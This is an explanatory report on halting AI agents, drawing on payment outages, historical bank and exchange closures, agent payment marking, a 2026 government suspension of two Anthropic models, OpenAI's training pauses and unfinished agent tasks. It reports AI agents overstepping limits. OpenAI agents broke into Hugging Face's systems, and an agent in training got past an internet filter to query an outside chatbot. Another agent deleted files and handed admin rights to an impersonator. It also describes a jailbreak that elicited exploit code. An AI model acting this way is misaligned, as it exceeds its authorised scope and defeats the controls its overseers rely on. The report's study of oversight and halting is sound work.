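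Demand would also move to other regions, where AI capacity is hard to add quickly. ThousandEyes, a monitoring company quoted by CRN, says AI hardware is specialised, expensive and in short supply, so an operator can't replace it as easily as a standard web server. Suppose a model provider serves 30% of its requests from the halted region, and its other regions are running at 80% of capacity. Those regions normally handle 70 of every 100 requests and could handle at most 87.5. If all the traffic moved there, one request in eight would fail, including requests from countries where nobody had ordered a halt. The faulty agents would still get answers to seven in eight of their requests and could retry the rest.

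Agents that use self-hosted models would be harder to halt. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) measured servers that run AI models with a program called Ollama and are exposed to the public internet. The five largest hosting providers accounted for 33.51% of the weighted observations, and the ten largest for 46.69%. The paper proposes that these providers warn customers about exposed servers and change unsafe default settings, which could make a large share of the servers safer. The same coordination would be much less effective at halting agents, since more than half of the exposed servers would keep running even if all ten providers cooperated.

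## Halting payments and markets: outages, bank holidays and exchange closures

Payment systems run on data centres and phone networks, so they can fail for the same reasons as cloud services. Governments and exchanges have also stopped payments and trading on purpose, once for more than four months, and economists have studied how those halts ended.

### Two failures, and what people paid with instead

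Visa's European payment system began to fail on the afternoon of Friday 1 June 2018. Visa handles European payments in two British data centres, which both run all the time so that either can take over from the other. A switch in the main centre partly failed, and the faulty system kept trying to synchronise with the second centre, which built up a backlog and slowed down too. A complete failure of the main centre might have done less damage. According to FinanceFeeds' *Visa hires external party to conduct review of latest system failure*, engineers did not manage to shut off the faulty system until about 19:10, after which the second centre processed almost everything normally.

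During Visa's 2018 outage in Europe, 5.2 million of 51.2 million transactions (10%) failed over about ten hours. Fewer purchases were lost, because people tried again. Of the 16 million cards used in Britain, 1.7 million had a payment fail, but Visa said the number fell to about 1.1 million after allowing for retries. DW's *Visa near 'normal' after outage in Europe* (2018) reported that most of the trouble was with chip-and-PIN payments and that Mastercard and American Express cards still worked. A shopper who had one of those cards or some cash could usually pay.

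On 8 July 2022, staff at the Canadian telecom company Rogers deleted a filter from some of its routers during an upgrade. Within minutes, a flood of routing information crashed the routers at the centre of the network. The outage lasted 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecom regulator. Rogers staff relied on the same network to reach the equipment and call each other, and they took about 14 hours to find the cause.

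Interac, which runs Canada's largest debit network and a popular service for sending money between bank accounts, also went down. Its backup circuits also depended on Rogers. Interac (2023) says it normally handles nearly 25 million transactions on a comparable day, which indicates the scale of the disruption but is not a count of failed payments. Interac has since added a second telecom supplier.

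Most businesses took only cash and credit cards on the day of the Rogers outage, according to iPhone in Canada's *Can’t Send Interac e-Transfers?* (2022). But Vixio's *Rogers Outage Met With Ministerial Action, Interac Adds Backup Supplier* reports that cash machines at several banks were down too. Someone with only a debit card might therefore have had no way to pay. Canada's industry minister told a House of Commons committee that hundreds of thousands of smaller businesses had to turn customers away. That sounds plausible, though nobody seems to have counted them.

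An authority that halts one payment rail can expect people to switch to another, as they did in 2018, but it should first check whether both depend on the same equipment.

### Bank holidays and a closed exchange

People can prepare for an ordered pause, and those in charge can set conditions for ending it. The table compares four well-known cases.

| Pause | Length | What stayed open | What had to happen before reopening |
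|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange, 1914 | 31 July to 12 December | From 12 August, trades through the exchange's clearing house at no less than the closing prices of 30 July | The government wanted the new Federal Reserve Banks in place; they opened on 16 November |
| US banks, 1933 | 6 to 13 March, longer for many banks | Limited payments for needs such as food, medicine and wages | Each bank needed a government licence |
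| Hong Kong stock and futures exchanges, 1987 | Four trading days, 20 to 23 October | No trading on either exchange | The exchanges set a date, but futures trading also needed a rescue |
| Greek banks, 2015 | 29 June to 20 July | Cash withdrawals of €60 a day and card payments within Greece | Greece needed a deal with its creditors and more funding from the European Central Bank |

The United States had a failed bank holiday and a successful one within a month in 1933. On 14 February Michigan's governor closed the state's banks to stop one Detroit bank from failing. Silber (2009) argues in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that this confirmed people's fear that banks were unsafe and set off a rush for cash across the country. Cash held by the public rose from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March. By 4 March every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals.

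President Franklin Roosevelt then closed all the banks from 6 March. He extended the closure beyond the planned four days, and on 12 March he explained on the radio how it would end. Banks that the Treasury had judged sound would reopen first in the 12 cities with Federal Reserve Banks, a day later in other cities with a clearing house, and then in smaller places. Depositors queued to put money back, and by the end of March they had returned $1.18 billion, two thirds of what they had withdrawn since early February.

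The inspection can't fully explain this. Nobody could properly examine thousands of banks in a week, and the economist Barrie Wigmore, quoted by Silber, found that the review had no standards for deciding which banks should reopen. But it left 4,215 banks, with almost $4 billion in deposits, still shut on 12 April. Depositors could see that some banks had not received a licence, even if the reasons were crude.

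Silber gives more weight to a guarantee. A law passed on 9 March let the Federal Reserve Banks issue emergency currency to banks, backed by the banks' assets. The Reserve Banks could still have refused to lend against risky assets, so Roosevelt promised in a telegram on 11 March to ask Congress to cover their losses. With that promise, a reopened bank could expect enough cash to pay every depositor. The public did not know about the telegram, but newspapers were already reporting that some bankers read the new law as a practical guarantee of all deposits.

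Share prices support the same conclusion. The Dow Jones index rose 15.34% on 15 March, the first day of trading after the closure. Silber finds this about twice the movement normally expected over the eight trading days since the last session, which is about 7%. He disputes Temin and Wigmore, who credit the stock market's recovery that year to Roosevelt's later policy of letting the dollar lose value. The returned cash is better evidence because it shows what people thought of their banks, but it can't show how much the inspection contributed, since depositors got the inspection and the guarantee together.

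In Hong Kong, the exchange's committee had no such plan when it met at 8:30 on 20 October 1987, hours after the record fall in New York. It closed the market for four days because it feared panic selling, bank runs and broker failures, and because some 250,000 trades were waiting to be settled. Government officials doubted that the closure should last so long, according to the Securities and Futures Commission's published extracts from the Davison Report, the official inquiry.

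The futures exchange, where investors bet on the future level of the share index, closed too. Some investors had sold futures and held shares to balance the risk, so a collapse of the futures market would have forced them to dump the shares. A guarantee company was meant to cover defaults by futures brokers, but it had only about HK$22.5 million in capital and reserves. By the end of 20 October, brokers had failed to pay HK$108 million in deposits owed on their contracts. Over the weekend the government, banks and brokers assembled a HK$2 billion loan, and the investors who held shares against futures promised not to sell the shares unless they also closed their futures positions.

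The share index still fell 33% when trading resumed on Monday 26 October. The guarantee company drew HK$1.795 billion of the first loan. A second HK$2 billion was ready by that night, but nobody had to use it.

The closure can't fairly be blamed for the whole fall, since markets around the world dropped that week and Hong Kong's prices did not yet reflect several days of bad news. Many of the unpaid deposits resulted from the fall on 19 October, before the exchange closed. But the closure also harmed people who had not bet on futures. All but two of the companies running unit trusts, which pool small investors' money, stopped paying out during the week. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Stock Exchange Closure* (1988) concluded that the decision to close had damaged Hong Kong's image overseas.

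The loan protected the futures exchange, but no one had guaranteed share prices, and probably no one could have, because a share has no fixed value. A bank deposit does, so a government can promise to pay it in full. An AI agent service that reopens after a fault is closer to the bank in this respect, because its provider can promise to refund wrong orders up to a stated amount.

The Greek government closed the country's banks after talks with its creditors broke down and the European Central Bank refused to increase emergency funding. Domestic card payments continued, so people could buy groceries, and many who had always paid cash began using cards. Selected branches opened for pensioners who had no cards. Importers were worse off because they needed permission to pay suppliers abroad. The bank holiday ended before depositors had regained confidence.

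Greek banks reopened after three weeks, but the last limits on moving money did not end until September 2019. The Greek government could not create euros, so it could not promise unlimited cash as Roosevelt had, and depositors still had reason to fear that Greece would leave the euro. The Athens stock exchange stayed shut for five weeks and fell about 16% on its first day back.

### New Street, the market outside the closed exchange

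The New York Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914, as the First World War was beginning, less than 15 minutes before the opening bell. Silber (2003), in *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?*, attributes the closure to a message from the Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, though most observers thought the reason was a build-up of sell orders from Europe. The message, which the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. passed on at 9:30 that morning, suggested that the exchange close. Every important regional exchange closed as well, but by mid-August brokers were meeting in New Street, behind the New York exchange, to buy and sell shares for cash.

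Silber studies this market using price quotations from the records of the exchange's emergency committee. About 35 brokers took part at its height. They traded an average of 8,000 to 12,000 shares a day in the autumn, and around 40,000 on some days in October. Before the closure, the exchange had traded about 250,000 shares a day in the same companies. New Street replaced about 3 to 5% of that volume on an average day, so the halt stopped most of the usual trade.

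The exchange tried to suppress the new market. It stopped its members from settling trades for the new market's brokers and persuaded the main financial newspapers not to print New Street prices. *The Morning Telegraph*, a theatre and racing paper, printed them anyway.

The exchange also offered an official alternative through its clearing house, but minimum prices made it useless whenever shares were worth less than on 30 July. A buyer had little reason to pay $50 there for a share that cost $45 in New Street. Clearing house business almost stopped when prices were low and recovered when they rose. Silber found that New Street gave traders a better market more than 60% of the time. Bender and Schneider have since added more prices to those he published, in *More News from New Street*.

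The New Street market weakened the halt but also made the closure easier to maintain. Silber argues that the Treasury could keep the exchange shut until the Federal Reserve Banks opened partly because people who badly needed to sell still could. The exchange's president called limited outside trading a safety valve. The street market disappeared once the exchange reopened its floor.

If an authority stops agents from paying by card, some may switch to bank transfers or digital currencies. The halt can still be effective if only a small share of payments moves, and a business with an urgent order can still pay for it. But the authority would have worse records of the payments that moved, just as most newspaper readers in 1914 could not follow New Street's prices.

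### Rushing to act before the halt

The prospect of a trading halt can make prices fall faster. Suppose an exchange will close for the day if share prices fall 7%, and they are already down 6%. An investor who needs cash by tomorrow, and had planned to sell gradually over the afternoon, now has a reason to sell everything at once. If enough investors do the same, their selling brings the fall to 7% and triggers the closure. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) shows in a theoretical model that traders who bring their trades forward can make prices swing more.

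In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading at a fixed threshold. It stopped the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January. On the second occasion, trading resumed for only a minute or two after the 15-minute pause before it was stopped for the day. The market had been open for less than half an hour, including the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

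The two limits were so close that the first pause left traders little room before a full closure. The speed of the second fall on 7 January fits the magnet effect well, but investors also had other reasons to sell, as the currency was weakening and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. A steep fall would reach 7% quickly with or without a circuit breaker, so the Chinese case alone can't settle the question.

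Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied individual shares on the Spanish exchange and found no magnet effect. When a Spanish share reaches its limit, the exchange holds an auction of about five minutes and then resumes normal trading. Investors lose much less by missing five minutes of trading than by missing the rest of the day, so they have less reason to rush to trade before the limit is reached. The result therefore casts doubt on a general magnet effect but doesn't rule one out for long closures.

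Fear of a closure may also have led people to withdraw cash in the weeks before the 1933 bank holiday. Indiana's governor publicly denied that he planned to close the banks, to quiet rumours from Chicago. But people who thought their bank would fail would also have withdrawn cash, and we can't separate the two groups using the weekly cash figures.

For AI agents, the risk of a rush before a pause depends on how much information owners and their agents have about the threshold. Suppose a card network announces that it will pause all agent payments when complaints about wrong orders reach 1,000 an hour, and it publishes the running count. When the count reaches 900, a firm that still has a week's supplies to buy could tell its agent to order everything at once, which the agent could do in seconds. Keeping the exact count private would reduce the rush but give owners less warning. A short pause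 with a known end would give them less reason to rush.

### Can a payment network recognise an agent?

All of this assumes that the network can identify agents' payments. When an agent enters a stored card number in an ordinary web shop, the payment looks much like one made by a person. The network receives the card number, the merchant, the amount and some technical details, but nothing that reliably identifies a program.

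Card companies and technology firms began introducing ways to mark agent payments in 2025. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent its own payment token, which the network and the customer's bank can recognise and cancel without cancelling the card. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent adds a digital signature to its web request, and the shop checks it against a published key to confirm that the agent is approved. The signature identifies the agent to the shop, but the card network needs information in the payment message itself to stop the payment.

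Google's Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard, uses signed records called mandates. One can record what the user authorised the agent to buy, and another can go to the payment network and bank, showing that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. If the packaging plant's maintenance manager approved the final order for the bearing, the network might use these records to let that payment through while stopping purchases that no person had checked.

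Some payments carry no comparable mark. x402, an open standard from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets a web service answer a program's request with a price. The program can then pay in a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to keep the value of a dollar or another currency. The public record shows the two addresses involved but not whether a person or a program controls them. The issuers of some stablecoins can freeze an address, but someone must first identify it as the faulty agent's.

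To see the effect of incomplete marking, suppose a card network handles one million payments in an hour. Agents make 10,000 of them, and 6,000 of those are marked. Faulty agents make 500 of these agent payments, but only 150 of the 500 are marked.

| What the network stops | Payments stopped | Faulty payments among them | Precision | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% | 100% |
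| Online payments with a stored card | 200,000 | 400 | 0.2% | 80% |
| Marked agent payments | 6,000 | 150 | 2.5% | 30% |
| Tokens of agents already identified as faulty | 100 | 100 | 100% | 20% |

Stopping marked payments spares nearly all human shoppers, but it misses 70% of the faulty payments. The example assumes that faulty agents are less likely than others to carry a mark. That seems realistic, because firms that register their agents probably also test them more carefully. If faulty agents carried marks as often as the rest, the same stop would reach 60% of their payments, and 5% of all the payments it stopped would be faulty.

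The network could refuse all agents that do not identify themselves, but it would first have to detect them. It could also encourage owners to mark their agents, for example by giving marked payments better protection in disputes. If stops regularly hit only marked agents, owners would learn to avoid the mark.

Stopping the payment also may not stop the purchase. A distributor that sends the bearing with an invoice may not expect payment for 30 days. A web shop may hold an order open until the card payment arrives, which is one way a halted agent can leave a purchase half done. Refunds need separate treatment because they usually go back to the card or token that paid. A network that blocked a faulty agent's token in both directions would also block refunds to its owner.

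## Halting AI at the model provider: the suspension of June 2026 and OpenAI's pauses

In June 2026 the US government told the American model provider Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its Claude models. Anthropic had no way of knowing which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Likewise, a card network that can't tell agents from shoppers has to stop both or neither.

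### Three days from release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was open to the public, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its requests and answers. The classifiers diverted requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

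Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around these safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy added that he was also worried about other companies' most advanced models.

There are conflicting accounts of the next day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. According to Fortune (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak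 or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text printed by News Times (2026). American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign engineers in California, including Anthropic's own.

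The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that evening that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m., and the first error came at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after the letter.

### What the two sides say about the jailbreak

The government cited national security, but the letter did not describe the danger. A US official later told Axios that the government had run its own tests (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Another official had said that other companies' models did not pose a comparable threat because none reached the level of Mythos. Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

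Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's own test, all eight of the other models it tried, including older Claude models and two from OpenAI, completed the same exploit task. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed well out of line with the research.

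If the test is right, the demonstration was harmless. Even so, a variation of the same trick might have unlocked something only Fable 5 could do, which may be what worried the government. Anthropic says no tester had found a jailbreak that broad, though it expects someone eventually will. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific finding, so outsiders can check Anthropic's argument much more easily than the government's.

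Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asked for a process set out in law and based on technical facts. No American law provides such a process for AI. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

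Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. An open letter led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, had over 40 signatures by the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported more than a hundred executives as signatories, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google. The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from defenders and that other leading models had the same weakness. They know the subject well, but many work for companies that want access to such models.

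### How access came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had rejected Anthropic's first fixes. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Each claim comes from only one side, but both could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap.

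Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with a new classifier trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, but this continued to affect programmers after access returned.

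On 26 June the Commerce Department dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex to its letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the annex named over 100 organisations, all American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

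The model with fewer safeguards came back first. It had few enough users for the government to approve them by name, while Fable 5 had too many for that. Foreign organisations in the Mythos programme had to wait longer, and on 3 July Axios still described the timing of releases to allied countries as uncertain.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

To obey the order without a blanket halt, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality at the time of each request. It had no reliable way to check, and the order took effect immediately.

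A passport check at sign-up would have solved only part of the problem. Many people reach a model through an employer's account or another firm's software, and the provider sees only the access key of that employer or firm. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a foreign employee's request can also reach a restricted model through an internal tool or an autonomous agent.

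Sorting by customer would not have worked well either. Suppose one in ten people at American software firms is a foreign national, spread randomly across firms. A firm with five people then has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of employing only Americans, and a firm with 50 has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰). A provider that cut off every customer with a foreign user would lose nearly all its larger customers.

Lutnick's letter warned of criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, which gave a provider another reason to block everyone. It would risk prosecution by letting one foreigner through, but mainly complaints and lost sales by shutting out a million Americans. Even a fairly accurate nationality check might have seemed too risky to rely on that evening.

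The lack of a nationality check may not fully explain the suspension. According to Axios, when Amodei realised that the letter meant taking the models offline and called Lutnick back, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the government wanted a blanket halt and used a rule about foreigners to get it. This was possible because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, whereas a company with reliable checks could have kept serving Americans.

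Nationality was also a poor proxy for risk. The government feared that hostile users would break the safeguards, but most foreign users were not hostile, and Americans could use the same prompts. An order to stop "all purchasing agents" would have a similar flaw if only some of them were faulty. It would also be hard for a provider to stop only purchasing agents, because it can see which tools a program offers the model but not always what they do. A tool called "submit_form" might place an order or book a dentist's appointment.

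### What stopped working

The best evidence comes from companies that logged their own failures. GitLab, which hosts software projects and offers AI agents to work on them, recorded errors for everyone who selected Fable 5 in its agent chat. Its incident record, *Duo* (2026), says users could manually choose another model. GitLab then lowered the error rates by removing Fable 5 from the service.

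Netlify, a web-hosting company, also found that Fable 5 requests through its AI gateway were failing. It posted a notice about six and a half hours after Willison's cut-off, according to Pingoru's copy of the notice, *Netlify incident* (2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned. Adding up outage hours from such notices would therefore badly underestimate how long the model was unavailable.

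Customers couldn't get around the halt by buying the model elsewhere. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Google's and Microsoft's clouds also sold the model, and all three restored access only after Anthropic's own services had. Using several clouds doesn't protect customers from a halt to a model like this, because one company can withdraw it from all of them.

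The suspension left automated programs more exposed than people. The error message in Willison's log included a plain-English recommendation to use Opus 4.8, which a person could follow in seconds. But a program written to call one named model may only detect that the request failed, then stop or retry the same request. It can continue only if its programmer gave it a second model to try. Greenberg Traurig also warns about software that automatically adopts the newest model. A firm using such software could have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June without deciding to, then lost access three days later.

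The effects on security work are harder to measure. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the halt cut this work short. Her account is plausible, and Anthropic says no other model does this work as well, but it is an expert's judgement about lost time and doesn't document any flaw that stayed open or attack that succeeded.

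Other claims have less evidence behind them. Fortune (2026) reported that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. They presumably had, since everyone did, but this doesn't show that any hospital had started to rely on a model released three days earlier. The trade press quickly turned to what such a halt could mean for businesses. For example, *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) presents the suspension as a warning to companies whose customer service runs on AI. Such concerns about a future halt are reasonable, but they aren't evidence of losses from this one.

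### What customers could use instead

The damage would have been far greater if Anthropic had lost all its models. Opus 4.8 and the others stayed available, so someone using Fable 5 to tidy up a spreadsheet could switch to one of them. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, and few firms can rebuild an important process around a new model that quickly. Some had not switched it on. GitHub (2026) left Fable 5 off by default for organisations using its coding assistant, and those that enabled it had to accept that Anthropic would keep their requests and the model's answers for up to 30 days.

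When work has been tested on only one model, switching to another means checking the replacement as well as changing a name in the program's settings. If the packaging plant's purchasing agent had moved to Fable 5, its owner would want to know that the older model still reads bearing dimensions correctly before letting the agent spend money. Greenberg Traurig adds that industry rules or promises to customers may require a review before the switch. A firm could do that review before a halt.

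The substitute also has to handle the extra demand. IsDown's log (2026) shows errors on Opus 4.8 from 10:03 p.m. on 12 June, four minutes after Willison's access ended. The timing suggests a rush of users from Fable 5, but Opus 4.8 had also had a 43-minute problem on 6 June, before the suspension, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records another problem, lasting 42 minutes, on 17 June. Errors affected several Claude models again on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). Without traffic figures, there is no good way to tell how many of these failures the suspension caused.

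These ordinary faults can stop an agent from finishing a task even when most requests succeed. On 16 June, about 10% of requests to Opus 4.8 failed for nearly two hours, according to a copy of Anthropic's notice kept by Pulsetic (2026). A person asking one question would usually get an answer, but the bearing order needed about twenty round trips between program and model. If each trip has an independent 10% chance of failing and the program stops at the first error, the chance of finishing is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Allowing one retry per step cuts each step's failure rate to 1% and raises the chance of finishing to 82%. Real failures often come in bursts, so an immediate retry would probably help less than this.

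### OpenAI's pauses

According to Perez, the government asked OpenAI in June to delay GPT-5.6, which most people could not yet use, and OpenAI complied under protest, releasing the model generally around 9 July. Customers had to wait, but no working program broke, because none had been built on the new model. Anthropic had told the government several times about its planned release and heard no objection, a source close to the company told Axios. An objection then would have caused much less disruption than one made three days after launch.

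OpenAI halted parts of its own work in August and September, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describe the August pause. The main reports on the September pause are Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and an Associated Press story from the same days.

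| Halt | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers | Anthropic's other models | About 14 days for approved users of Mythos 5, 18 for Fable 5 |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by rewarded practice) aimed at deployment, for its latest models | Models already released | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
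| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Apparently the public services | No announced end by 7 October |

The August pause did not affect customers because it applied to training. OpenAI could also decide what to stop, when to stop it and which work met its tighter controls, whereas Anthropic had one evening to carry out an order from outside the company.

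The September pause came closer to halting agents themselves. Press Trust of India traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the statement could literally cover customers' agents too. But the press took it to mean a pause in training, and there seem to be no reports of customers losing access.

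OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

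## What AI agents leave unfinished when they are halted mid-task

A halt prevents an agent's next step but does not undo the steps it has already taken. A shop still has the agent's order, a bank has set aside money for a purchase, and a colleague who received one email is waiting for the next. An unfinished commitment is an obligation that a halted agent took on but neither completed nor cancelled.

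When an agent is halted, other agents may still be waiting for it or working on its behalf. Suppose an agent arranging a trip asks a second agent, which runs on another provider's model, to book a hotel room. Halting the first agent won't stop the second from booking a room that nobody will use. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore argues that any system for stopping agents has to track the tasks they have delegated.

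Few cases of agents cut off mid-task have been documented. After the June suspension, GitLab and Netlify reported failed requests but did not say what work those failures left half-done. Recorded stops of any kind are also rare. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. He also cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to the owner's. The evidence on unfinished work comes mostly from laboratory tests and older kinds of software.

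### A half-booked trip

Suppose the packaging plant asks an agent to arrange an engineer's trip abroad to inspect a machine. The agent books a $600 flight, then a $400 hotel, then a visa appointment with a nonrefundable $100 fee. The airline holds an unpaid seat for a day and gives full refunds within 24 hours of purchase. The hotel places a $400 hold on the plant's card and allows free cancellation until two days before arrival.

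| The halt comes after | Flight | Hotel | Visa appointment | Who bears the loss | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reserves a seat | On hold, unpaid | None | None | The airline, which can't sell the seat for a day; the plant, if the fare rises | The hold expires |
| It sends the payment, but no reply arrives | Paid or unpaid; the agent's program can't tell | None | None | The plant, if it pays twice | Ask the airline before paying again |
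| The airline confirms | Paid | None | None | The plant, up to $600 | Book the rest by hand, or cancel within 24 hours |
| The hotel confirms | Paid | Booked, $400 set aside | None | The plant; also the hotel, if it can't collect for an empty room | Book the appointment by hand, or cancel both bookings |
| The agent pays the visa fee | Paid | Booked | Fee paid, no date | The plant, up to $1,100 | Someone with the login picks a date |
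| The consulate confirms a date | Paid | Booked | Booked, but the engineer doesn't know | The plant, if the engineer misses the appointment | Forward the confirmations |

The loss can jump at a deadline. Suppose the halt comes just after the hotel confirms, nobody at the plant steps in, and the trip then falls through. If the agent resumes after 20 hours, it can cancel both bookings for free, but if it resumes after 25 hours, the plant has already lost $600.

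The plant could reduce the risk by having the agent book the visa appointment first, since a halt right afterwards would put only $100 at stake. But the fare may rise in the meantime, and some consulates want to see a flight reservation before they issue a visa.

### All or nothing

Programmers have dealt with interrupted work for decades. Their oldest tool is the atomic transaction, a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. To move $600 between two accounts, the database first writes the planned changes to a log. If the power fails after it has changed only one account, it uses the log to finish or reverse the transfer when it restarts. But the database controls only its own records, so it can't take back an email that announced the payment.

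Two-phase commit extends the idea to several databases. A coordinator asks the airline, the hotel and the consulate whether each can go ahead. Each checks, reserves the item if it can, and votes. If all vote yes, the coordinator tells them to commit, and if any votes no, it tells them all to abort. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) explains that a yes vote is binding.

If the coordinator fails after the voting, the airline may be bound by its yes vote without knowing the outcome. It can't release the seat, because the coordinator may already have told the hotel to commit, and it can't issue the ticket, because the consulate may have voted no. The seat stays blocked until the coordinator returns.

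Gray and Lamport, in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, replace the single coordinator with 2F + 1 coordinators, any F + 1 of which can reach a decision. With F = 2, the system has five coordinators and survives the loss of two. This works well against separate breakdowns but doesn't help against a blanket halt if all five run in the halted cloud.

Two-phase commit also suits travel bookings poorly for commercial reasons, since an airline is unlikely to let an outside program hold its seats indefinitely. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) add that long transactions can severely slow a busy system.

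A lease solves the blocking problem by setting an expiry time. The airline's one-day hold is a lease, and so are the registrations that Amazon's servers lost in October 2025. If the agent disappears, the seat automatically goes back on sale when the hold expires. But a lease also expires when someone merely pauses an honest agent, and its expiry does not reverse anything the agent did while holding it.

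### Undoing, retrying and going back

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a looser method, the saga, in 1987. A saga splits a long job into short transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. If the visa appointment falls through, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight. Nothing has to stay locked for the whole job, but outsiders can see and act on each step before the job has succeeded.

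Korth, Levy and Silberschatz examined that problem in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990), seeking to undo one transaction while leaving intact the work of others who had relied on it. Suppose a colleague sees the engineer's booking and buys a ticket for the same flight. Cancelling the engineer's seat leaves the colleague with a valid ticket and perhaps no reason to travel. Compensation also can't recover the consulate's fee or make somebody forget a message. It needs a working program to carry it out, and the halt may have just stopped that program.

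Retrying may also buy a second ticket if the agent's first payment went through but the reply got lost. An idempotency key, a unique code attached to the request, prevents this. The airline's server stores the code with the result, and if the same code arrives again, it returns the old result without charging the card again. The key can't cancel an unwanted first purchase, and it works only if the server supports idempotency keys and still has this one stored when the agent retries.

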